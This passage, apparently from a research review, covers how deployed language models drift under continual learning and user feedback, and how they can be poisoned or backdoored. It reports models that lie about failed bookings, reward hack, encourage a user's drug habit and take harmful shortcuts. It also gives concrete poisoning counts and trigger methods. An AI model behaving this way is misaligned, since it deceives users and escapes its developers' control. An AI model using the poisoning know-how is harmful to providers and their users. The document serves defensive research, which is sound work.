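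Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the spread, although the model still cheated. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Another group, Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same idea beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents. Its answers then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to reward hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for reward-hacking models not trained on the documents. Training a model to express the views its developers want therefore does not ensure that it will generalise from later training as they intend.

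Lying about a failed booking is also a reward hack, because the model wins approval without doing the task. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour often carried over from one experimental setting to another. The behaviour that carried over falls well short of blackmail, and their experiments do not show whether gaming users' approval leads to misalignment as broad as cheating on code does.

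### Agents that change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean harmful changes in agents that improve themselves through experience. The study covers agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

Memory alone was enough to weaken refusals. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model with fixed weights, worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote notes on strategies that had helped. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and carried out 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. (In the remaining quarter it neither refused nor succeeded.)

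The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records linked a harmful shortcut to past success. In one, a medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, the agents took harmful shortcuts in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the records. Telling the agents to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the rate to 51.4%.

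These changes can be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour on the test questions collapsed.

Damage to the weights was more gradual. Shao and colleagues followed models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions, and the models' safety scores declined over 200 steps. The self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful, so the decline looks more like forgetting than value drift. The refund case is much closer to value drift because the rating rewarded the wrong behaviour.

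### When repetition amplifies a trait

If a slightly sycophantic model helps produce its own training data, the sycophancy might grow with every update. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They gave a model a trait, trained the next model on its outputs, and repeated the process. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points out of 100 above that of the first model with the trait, from the fourth cycle on.

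With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly stayed level or faded. When models trained on free-form documents, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. This amplification was also fragile. In one supervised test, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but nearly disappeared when it had learned from 26. Models with strongly amplified traits often became incoherent, and one eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

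By contrast, continual DPO amplified traits under many settings, sometimes to an extreme, though the answers usually remained coherent. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues treated the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued training from the newest weights. When they instead started every cycle from the original weights, amplification mostly vanished, and in the one exception, growth stopped after the second cycle. Restarting removes the changes from earlier cycles, which would otherwise add up as each cycle pushes the model further from the original.

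The supervised experiments also usually restarted from the original weights, so they offer less reassurance about supervised updates that build on one another. The researchers used small data sets and only 12 test questions per trait, and they assumed a preference for the newest model instead of collecting one from users. Even so, the study gives providers the practical option of retraining from an approved checkpoint at each release. Restarting would limit the build-up of small changes but would not correct feedback that is already biased, and the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments needed only a few rounds to learn from such feedback.

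### Three routes to changed values after release

Some AI safety researchers argue that the values of more capable learning agents could change in three ways. The first is that developers lose control over what the model learns from. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but after release the model learns from whatever job it is doing. The researchers compare this to salespeople who become more manipulative, or people paid by the hour who become less honest about their time. Experiments with simulated users support this first argument.

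The second route is reflection. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses "value systematization" to describe an agent coming to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, as when a person who starts with common-sense morality becomes a utilitarian. The argument is that an agent may need to question its subgoals to work well and might go on to question its main goals, with lasting memory preserving its conclusions. One objection is that an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers can build agents that don't question their instructions. Drift by this route is a forecast based on reasoning and analogy.

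Values could also spread between copies of a model through shared memories or shared updates. Values that motivate a model to influence its successors would be especially likely to spread. In some indirect cases, chatbot personas have already encouraged users to post prompts that recreate them elsewhere. Shao and colleagues showed that an agent's stored experience can change its behaviour, but the direct spread of long-term goals between copies remains a prediction.

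The same researchers suggest keeping what an agent learns in readable text and limiting how far the agent can move from the version that testers examined. Readable records helped in the refund case, where Shao and colleagues could trace the collapse to a particular incident in the logs. But the coding agent's notes were readable too, and its refusals still fell by almost half. Text memories are also easy to copy, which could help bad values spread.

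Another suggestion is continued character training, in which developers keep reinforcing the model's intended values, perhaps briefly before each daily release. This would also let them correct new problems quickly. The evidence so far is limited. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned values early kept their lead after chemistry training, but the chemistry data did not reward different values. Shao and colleagues added safety training after one model had trained itself, and its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

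The researchers think AI companies are fairly unlikely to offer the public agents with unlimited, unreadable updates. They expect open-source versions to appear anyway, and if those were much more capable, companies would be under pressure to follow.

### Why rehearsing refusals may miss drift

Williams and colleagues ran the closest test of rehearsal against drift, mixing two public safety data sets into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when these sets supplied up to 75% of the data. In the two-weight example, giving the old lesson three times the weight of the new one would keep the refusal at 0.75 on a request where the two disagreed. A language model is far more complicated, but the small effect in the experiment suggests that the safety examples and the users' ratings mostly concerned different situations.

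A model can refuse every request in a replay buffer and still encourage a vulnerable user's drug habit, because none of the stored examples covers that conversation. Once the model answers the stored examples correctly, they produce almost no gradient, so they do little to prevent drift. Some drift, such as lying about a booking, has little to do with refusals.

Rehearsal can also make drift harder to detect. In the same experiments, mixing in safety data improved the models' results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, even where it did little to reduce the harm. When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored the same as the original on those tests. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their Qwen models' scores on a standard sycophancy test changed by no more than about four points, while the models' support for at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. *Conditional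 misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when particular triggers are present.

Developers could instead rehearse situations where approval and good conduct conflict, such as a dependent user asking for encouragement or a customer who would prefer not to hear about an error. They would have to foresee these conflicts, and the booking assistant's switch from lying to discouraging travel shows how easily they could miss one. For testing, they could give the model the same request from users with different backgrounds, or compare its answers to people who are at fault with its answers to people who are not. They could also have another model review real conversations, though only the company with access to those conversations can do this. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, this kind of review caught open encouragement of harm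 but could miss subtler manipulation.

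## Experiments on poisoned interactions

Data poisoning is a deliberate attempt to change a model, unlike the value-drift experiments, where users wanted encouragement, reassurance or a refund and changed the model as a side effect. *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022) gave an early description of the basic situation, in which a provider routinely retrains a language model on its users' text and one user slips artificial examples into that text.

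If a model trains only once, an attacker has to place all the poisoned data beforehand without knowing whether it will work. If the model keeps learning from the public, the attacker can try each new version, see what changed and adjust the next contribution. The attacker can also spread the poison over many updates, so a developer who inspects each batch separately may find nothing unusual. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020), a study of image classifiers, notes that poison can arrive gradually and at any time, and that poison in one task's training data can damage performance on another task.

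Experiments on poisoning differ most in their threat models, meaning what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. Some attackers can only chat and vote, while others can edit the training code. An attack that needs access to the code is weak evidence about what an ordinary user could do.

### Harmful examples among ordinary data

Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama's refusals with 100 harmful examples, but they controlled the whole training set. Alssum and colleagues study a commercial arrangement in which the customer supplies only the new data, some of which may be harmful. They tested replay with up to 30% harmful data. A customer who uploads examples writes both the requests and the answers, while someone who only chats with a model writes just the requests.

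In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether requests alone can weaken a model's refusals. In their system, an adapter trains on each message the user sends and lasts until the conversation ends. The attacker has no more access than any other user. Each of the 100 attack conversations had twelve messages that started harmlessly and moved in small steps towards a harmful request. The adapter trained on the first eleven, and a judge model scored the answer to the twelfth. Gradual escalation can also weaken refusals in a model with frozen weights, so the researchers ran every conversation both with and without adapter updates.

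Across four small models, updating raised the attack success rate by an average of 13 percentage points when the model answered once, and by 22 points when the attacker could draw ten answers and needed only one to succeed. With ten answers, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 20% to 51%. The researchers then kept the conversations the same but trained the adapter on other text, such as harmless questions about the same subject or harmful questions about a different one. Most of the increase disappeared, so that effect depended on training the adapter on harmful text close to the final request.

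The damage was narrow and short-lived. Without the earlier conversation in its context, an attacked Qwen3-8B adapter complied with the final request from its own conversation 8% of the time and with the other 99 requests 2.1% of the time, compared with 1% before the attack. Deleting the adapter when the conversation ends removes this remaining effect, but a provider that merged such adapters into a shared model would lose that protection.

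Text memories can pick up harmful material without any attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) gave agents ordinary conversations and checked what the agents wrote in their long-term memory files. For Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, routine chats left entries almost as harmful as those from deliberate injections. A defence that looks only for malicious users would miss these entries.

### Dishonest ratings

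An attacker who can only rate answers needs the model to produce a false one first. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker uses prompts that make the model sometimes give a true answer and sometimes a false one, then votes for the false one. If the model always gave the false answer, the vote would barely change the model.

Researchers, most of them at MIT, trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the question the researchers later asked. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports a similar problem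 one step earlier in training, in the reward model, which learns to predict people's choices. Poisoned preferences hardly affected its evaluation scores.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 rated answers, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining about the animal and the news. False claims appeared in 16% of its answers only when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings. But just 200 poisoned ratings were enough to make the model write insecure code, skipping a security check in 60% of its solutions. The researchers suggest that ratings can shift a model towards something it already does more easily than they can teach it something new. Refusals may be vulnerable too, because a safety-trained model can often still produce the harmful answer, but the study did not test refusals.

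Honest ratings did little to dilute the attack. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones still produced the false answer 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned ratings all pushing in the same direction, while honest ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them. Tolerating noise is therefore not enough to prevent such attacks. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method of learning from users' replies that copes well with irrelevant ones, but acknowledges that the method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones.

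Most of these results come from a training method that uses up-votes and down-votes on individual answers. With DPO, which compares pairs of answers, the effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free writing. The main experiments also tested the models straight after the poisoned training, so they show that the effect outlasts a conversation but not whether it survives later updates.

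### Hidden triggers and the number of poisoned documents

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a phrase or pattern that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Ordinary tests miss this behaviour because they do not contain the trigger. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a chosen phrase trigger bad outputs, and larger models were easier to poison.

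*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how many examples an attacker needs. The researchers assumed an attacker who can place documents in the pretraining data, for example by publishing them on the web. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each document contained some normal text, a trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it.

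The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison was a far smaller share of their data. The 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the standard data set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. The same attack can therefore look harmless as a percentage because the data set is bigger. For example, 250 poisoned conversations make up 2.5% of 10,000 conversations but 0.025% of a million. A provider that tolerated 0.1% bad data would reject the smaller set but accept the larger one, even if it contained 1,000 poisoned conversations.

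Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, which is closer to what happens after release. They summarised the results with a fitted curve for the attack success rate:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the data set and k is the number of poisoned examples. With 20 poisoned examples, the curve gives 61% for a data set of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. With 50, it gives about 85% for both. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the curve describes these experiments and is not a general law.

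The learning rate affected the attacks more than the amount of clean data did. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained to switch to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest value. Smaller updates therefore force an attacker to supply more poisoned examples, but they also slow down learning from clean data.

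Later training weakened these triggers at very different speeds. When the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples brought the trigger's success rate close to zero. In the pretraining experiments, clean text weakened the trigger slowly. Directly teaching the right behaviour worked faster. 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's German trigger to below 30%. Developers can do this without knowing the trigger, but in a public stream the attacker can keep adding new poison as the old poison fades.

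The pretraining result may not carry over to models that learn from users. The attacker wrote whole documents, whereas a user who votes can only choose among the model's own answers. Nothing in the clean data contradicted the poison, because ordinary text never contains the trigger, but plenty of correct text would contradict a false claim about a well-known subject. Gibberish is also easier to teach than a complicated harmful behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not show that a pretraining backdoor survives realistic safety training. The number of poisoned documents needed may not be constant everywhere, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling that depends on the training regime. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are the better guide for a model that keeps learning, and there too the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than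 their share of the data.

Experiments on image classifiers test more directly whether triggers survive continual learning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known kinds of trigger while a network learned its first task. All three stopped working after the network had learned two or three more tasks. They then designed triggers that rely on the units that change least between tasks, and these kept working under six methods of continual learning. A method that protects important weights from change will also protect a backdoor that depends on them. But to plant the lasting triggers, the attacker had to alter the training code or control the training of a whole task, which no chatbot user can do.

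### Material that makes a learner forget

An attacker can also try to damage what the model already knows. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who has a copy of an image classifier and can alter all the images for its next task, but has none of the old data. The attacker uses the classifier to reconstruct rough versions of the old images, then calculates small changes to the new images so that training on them harms performance on the old tasks as much as possible. The "reckless" version of the attack ignores performance on the new task, while the "cautious" version tries to preserve it so that a developer who checks only the latest results sees nothing wrong. Abbasi and colleagues report that the attack worked against a range of methods that limit changes to important weights.

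Other attacks erase one chosen task. In *PACOL* (2023), the classifier forgets the target task while its performance on others may seem unaffected, and the poison was harder for filters to detect than other kinds. The equivalent in a language model would be to weaken refusals about one subject while barely changing the average refusal rate. However, the attacks may not transfer directly, because they depend on tiny numerical changes to pixels, which have no exact counterpart in text. They also require the model's weights, which an attacker can get for an open model but not for one behind a chat service.

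Rehearsal protects against forgetting only if the right examples are replayed. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026) gave an insider control over which stored images a classifier replayed. The insider could not alter any image or label, and had to keep the amount of replay fixed and the mix of classes close to normal. On a standard set of ten image classes, the attack still cut accuracy with ordinary replay from 50% to between 25% and 29%. Because the amount of replay was fixed, each extra replay of one class meant one fewer of another. A developer who checks only a safety buffer's size and overall balance could miss this kind of tampering, and would also need to test each category of refusal.

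### How a replay buffer can rehearse poison

A replay buffer filled from users' conversations can also store poisoned ones. A common way to fill the buffer is reservoir sampling, which gives every past example the same chance of being in it, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose a provider keeps 10,000 conversations out of a million, and 250 of the million are poisoned. On average, the buffer will hold 2.5 poisoned conversations, with a 92% chance of holding at least one. If each update replays a tenth of the buffer, a poisoned conversation that stays there for 300 updates will be replayed about 30 times. Without the buffer, the model would have trained on it once. A buffer that favours rare or surprising examples could contain a higher proportion of poisoned conversations than the stream it samples from.

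In *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021) measured how mislabeled examples in a replay buffer affect image classifiers. They gave some of the training images random wrong labels and filled the buffer by reservoir sampling. On handwritten digits, final accuracy fell from 59% when 20% of the labels were wrong to 27% when 60% were wrong. The wrong labels also made the network forget its first task faster, because replay kept training it on them.

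Their remedy holds new images in a temporary buffer and keeps those that most resemble the others with the same label. Combined with a way of learning from images without their labels, this raised accuracy on the digits to about 85% at both noise levels. On photographs from the web with naturally occurring errors, the filter lowered accuracy from 48% to 40%. The filter also assumes that correct examples form the largest group. This is reasonable for random mistakes, but an attacker can create a large group on purpose by submitting many similar examples.

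A fixed safety buffer avoids this contamination because users cannot poison the examples that the model rehearses. The provider writes or approves these examples before release and never adds users' conversations automatically. The provider also keeps the examples private, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out which refusals the buffer doesn't cover.

Such a buffer need not go out of date quickly. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) studied poison that stays inactive in a released model until later fine-tuning activates it. The defence combines a safety buffer with a penalty on updates that would make the model less safe. Reusing the original buffer through three rounds of fine-tuning worked about as well as building a new one each time. In a longer test of 3,000 steps, the harmful behaviour appeared in 0.0% of cases with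 the defence and 72.0% without it, and over-refusal was 5.2%. The penalty may account for much of this effect, and the test does not measure the buffer's contribution separately.

A private buffer does not clean the new data. If an attacker uses votes to spread a false claim about the stock market, rehearsing refusals about weapons will not correct it. Providers therefore also need defences where users' data enter training.

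### Defences where data enter

Filtering works best when poisoned messages look harmful. Feng, Qu and colleagues ran a safety classifier on every incoming message, and it flagged all 100 attack conversations before the final request, on average at the sixth or seventh message. The test covered only attacks, so it did not measure the false alarm rate. Attacks that avoided openly harmful messages would probably have passed more easily, but in two experiments of that kind, updating the adapter gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

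Checking the weights after an update was a poor way to detect attacks. Another detector looked for signs that the adapter had made a fixed set of harmful answers more likely. It flagged none of the 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. A version that examined every update separately flagged 80% of the attack conversations and 81% of the harmless ones, so it could not tell them apart. The attacks had mainly affected one request each, so they barely changed the likelihood of a general set of harmful answers.

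Content filters are poorly suited to catching poisoned votes, because an up-vote for a false but plausible headline looks like any other up-vote. The sign of an attack is that many votes support the same unusual answer. The experiments suggest that an attacker needs a certain number of examples, and limits per user make that number harder to reach. If 100 votes are enough and each account can contribute five per update, the attacker needs 20 accounts to finish in one update. But a single account could contribute the same 100 votes over 20 updates, which takes just over four days if the model updates every five hours. A limit therefore has to apply over a long period, and it helps only if new accounts are hard to get. None of these experiments tested such limits. Meta has studied a related approach that tries to distinguish trolls from helpful users.

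Some researchers try to calculate the worst damage an attacker could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) does this for attackers who watch the learner and adapt, and applies the method to learning from human ratings. The reward model in that test was a simple weighted sum of features from an existing language model, so such guarantees are still far from covering a whole chatbot.

Provenance records show who supplied each example, when, and which updates used it. They let developers investigate an attack, though they don't stop one. A developer who finds one poisoned rating can use the records to find the rest of that account's contributions and the first update that included them. But keeping these records means storing detailed logs of what users said, which is a real loss of privacy.

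Delaying training on new data gives patterns time to emerge. Five similar votes might mean nothing on Monday, but 100 by Friday would stand out. The delay also makes an attacker wait longer to see whether anything worked. The drawback is that the data are no longer on-policy. If the model is updated every five hours, answers held for a week would come from a version more than 30 updates old. A developer could delay only safety-related data and immediately use ordinary signals, such as whether a programmer kept a line of code.

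Restoring an old checkpoint is the surest way to remove poison from the weights, provided that the checkpoint is older than the poison. A slow attack makes this difficult. At one update every five hours, a month-long campaign would affect 144 versions, and the developer would have to discard them all and lose a month of legitimate learning. A hidden trigger could stay unnoticed for much longer. Restoring the weights also doesn't change the stored data, so the restored model will train on the attacker's examples again unless the developer removes them from the logs and the replay buffer.

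## Experiments comparing rehearsal and replay buffers

A provider with a private safety buffer can rehearse it by training the model either to write the approved answers again or to reproduce the raw scores that an approved version of the model gave to every possible next word. Both methods reduce forgetting, but the resulting models behave very differently on requests outside the buffer.

### Replaying answers and replaying scores

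Plain experience replay is ordinary rehearsal, in which the model trains again on the stored answers. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) proposed replaying logits instead. Logits are the raw scores a network gives each possible output before converting them into probabilities. Dark experience replay saves the logits with each stored example and penalises the network for moving away from them. Logits contain more information than the answer alone because they also reflect the probability the network gave every other answer.

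One formula covers both methods and their combination:

L = CE(new examples) + β · CE(stored answers) + α · ‖h(x) − z‖²

CE (cross-entropy) is the usual next-word loss, h(x) is the current model's logits on a stored example, and z is the saved logits. The last term sums the squared differences between h(x) and z. Plain experience replay sets α to zero, dark replay sets β to zero, and the combined method, DER++, sets neither to zero.

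In one training step, the program draws a batch of new examples and computes the loss on them. It draws another batch from the buffer, runs the current model on it, and adds the penalty for differing from the stored answers, the stored logits or both. A single gradient update lowers the total. In the original method, each new example then has a chance of being stored in the buffer with its current logits. Training with a fixed safety buffer skips this step.

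Suppose an answer can open with only two words, one that refuses and one that complies. On a stored harmful request, the approved model gave them logits of 3 and 0, which made a refusal 95% likely. Training on users' data has moved both logits to 1, so a refusal is now 50% likely. Dark replay has a penalty of (1 − 3)² + (1 − 0)² = 5 and pulls the logits back toward 3 and 0, where the penalty is zero. Plain replay also makes a refusal more likely, but it keeps raising the probability past 95% because its loss reaches zero only at 100%. If the approved model had given both words a logit of 1, dark replay would have kept a refusal at 50%.

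Buzzega and colleagues tested the methods on image classifiers that learned ten kinds of photograph, two at a time. Final accuracy was 20% without replay. With 200 stored images, it rose to 45% with plain replay, 62% with dark replay and 65% with both. With 5,120 stored images, all three scored between 82% and 85%, so saved logits helped most when the buffer was small.

### Rival methods

Several other methods try to protect old learning, some without storing examples. Elastic weight consolidation, from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), makes important weights harder to change. It adds the penalty

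(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ_safe)²

where θᵢ_safe is a weight's value after safety training and Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to that weight. Buzzega and colleagues suggest that these estimates become unreliable as training moves the network away from where it was when they were made.

Learning without forgetting keeps a frozen copy of the safety-trained model. As the new model learns from users' data, training keeps its outputs or internal activations close to the copy's on that same data. The method needs no old examples, but it compares the two models on harmful requests only if users send some.

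A-GEM uses stored examples to check the direction of each update. If the gradient on users' data conflicts with the gradient on the safety buffer, it removes the conflicting part:

g_new − [(g_new · g_safe)/|g_safe|²] g_safe

If the safety gradient is (2, 1) and the user gradient is (−1, 1), A-GEM corrects the user gradient to (−0.6, 1.2), whose dot product with (2, 1) is zero. Because A-GEM protects the average loss over the buffer, one kind of refusal can weaken if another strengthens. Its slower predecessor, GEM, protected each old task separately (*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, 2018).

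Model merging happens after training is over. MagMax, the version tested for safety, compares how far each weight moved during safety training with how far it moved during later training, then keeps the larger change.

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between blocks of safety training and blocks of training on users' data. When 10% of the users' data was harmful, models trained with alternation alone, in equal blocks, gave harmful answers to 46.0% of test requests. The rate was 48.4% with only 100 safety steps for every 900 user steps, and 51.6% with no safety steps. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving the model far from its state at the end of the previous block, which lowered the rate by up to 6.5 points.

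The simplest alternative is to mix safety examples into the new data, which is the same as plain experience replay if the examples come from the original safety training. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) popularised this approach, but its experiments used LLaMA models that had no earlier safety training. The results therefore show how many examples it takes to teach refusals, and preserving them may take fewer.

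### The comparison in Unforgotten Safety

Alssum and colleagues tested all these methods on models they had safety-trained themselves. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with detailed refusals and 5,000 similar-looking but harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews or 10,000 coding problems. The safety buffer was 5% of the size of the new data, so it held 250 examples for mathematics and film reviews and 500 for code. In a harder version of the test, a tenth of the new data was harmful requests with harmful answers.

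The table gives attack success rates for mathematics and code, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The last column gives over-refusal after mathematics training with 10% harmful data. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

| Method | Maths, clean data | Code, clean data | Maths, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 86.9% | 1.3% |
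| Dark replay | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 6.8% | – |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 8.7% | – | – | – |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 9.3% | – | – | – |
| Lisa | 0.0% | – | 1.8% | 1.2% | 18.0% |
| Safety-data mixing | – | – | 5.8% | 7.2% | – |

With clean data, the methods that used stored safety examples did best. Dark replay cut attack success after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.5%, while the share of problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Refresh learning, which replays examples and makes the model unlearn a little before each step, reduced attack success even further, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 87.3%. Elastic weight consolidation protected refusals poorly during mathematics training and cut the coding score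 from 20.7% to 8.5%.

Harmful data changed the ranking. A-GEM became much less effective, probably because harmful answers contradict the buffer. Learning without forgetting still worked with 10% harmful data but failed with 20%, when its attack success rate reached 55.6%. Dark replay's rate was 3.5% with 20% harmful data and 4.8% with 30%. Alssum and colleagues suggest that distillation works badly when the new data is very unlike what the frozen copy learned from. But in the main results, learning without forgetting has the same attack success rates, to the decimal place, with clean data and with 10% harmful data on all three tasks. This is odd given how badly the method did with 20%, so the experiment should be repeated.

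Alssum and colleagues conclude that dark replay offers the best balance of safety and usefulness. But attack success was lower with Lisa on two of the three poisoned tasks, so the case for dark replay depends partly on its slightly better task scores and lower over-refusal. On Mistral-7B trained on mathematics, attack success was 7.1% with dark replay and 19.5% with Lisa. On Gemma-2B, it was 4.0% with dark replay and 0.6% with Lisa, but the model trained with Lisa solved far fewer problems.

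Ordinary fine-tuning produced very little over-refusal because the model had almost stopped refusing requests altogether. The comparison omits the over-refusal rate before fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether dark replay caused its 14.4% over-refusal rate or preserved over-refusal from the earlier safety training.

### Separating answers from scores

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested the two replay signals separately on the released instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model learned to complete code, then to summarise German news, then to answer science questions. Training on each task used 5,000 task examples and the same 500-example buffer: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 similar but harmless requests with helpful answers.

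Without replay, all six possible task orders left both models less safe than at the start. Average attack success rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Task order had a large effect. When Llama learned the science questions first, attack success after that task was 10.4%, but when it learned them last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. A developer who tests each new data set only on a fresh copy of the approved model could therefore underestimate the damage it would do later in a sequence.

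The table compares the methods on three of the orders. The easy and hard columns give over-refusal on two sets of harmless lookalikes.

| Model and method | Attack success | Over-refusal, easy | Over-refusal, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
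| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, before training | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay (training on the stored answers, as in plain experience replay) nearly eliminated harmful compliance in Mistral, but the model then refused two-thirds of the hard harmless requests. Distillation, as in dark replay, kept both harmful compliance and refusals of these harmless requests near their starting rates. The pattern held when the researchers repeated one order with other random seeds. Because replay involved slightly more updates than ordinary fine-tuning, they also ran a control with the same number of updates but no replay loss, which changed the average rates by at most 3.3 points.

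When training begins, the model is identical to the one that supplied the saved logits, so the distillation penalty is zero. It grows only if training on a new task changes the model's answers to the buffered requests. Distillation can therefore stop refusals from weakening, but it does not create refusals that the starting model lacked. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado filled the buffer with harmful requests that the starting model already refused. Distillation preserved those refusals, but Mistral still complied with nearly half of the test requests.

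Supervised replay starts with a loss to reduce, because the stored refusals differ from what the model would have written. Training on them keeps making refusals more likely, even for requests outside the buffer, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones.

This also explains why dark replay left attack success at 0.5% in one study and 46.7% in the other. Alssum and colleagues took their saved logits from a model they had just trained to refuse, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took theirs from an off-the-shelf Mistral that complied with half the harmful requests. In both cases, distillation kept the model close to its starting point. Distillation also preserved over-refusal in Llama, which was fairly safe at the start but refused 72.4% of the hard harmless requests.

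A provider should therefore fix an approved model's known faults before using it as the reference for distillation. If testers later find a new fault, the provider can correct it with supervised examples, then use the corrected model to generate new logits once testers approve it.

Using both signals gave Llama a low attack success rate with less over-refusal than supervised replay alone. On Mistral, the combination reduced over-refusal only slightly and made the model somewhat less safe. With the combination, the attack success rate stayed below its starting value in all six orders on both models, averaging 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. Scores on the new tasks did not reflect these differences in safety and over-refusal. Mistral's code score stayed between 53 and 54 with every method, although its hard over-refusal rate ranged from 4% to 66%.

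### Why the refusal direction was a poor guide

Developers could try monitoring a model's internal activity instead of testing its behaviour after every update. Andy Arditi and colleagues had previously found that refusal in 13 models depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity, roughly the difference between its average activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Removing that direction almost eliminated refusals.

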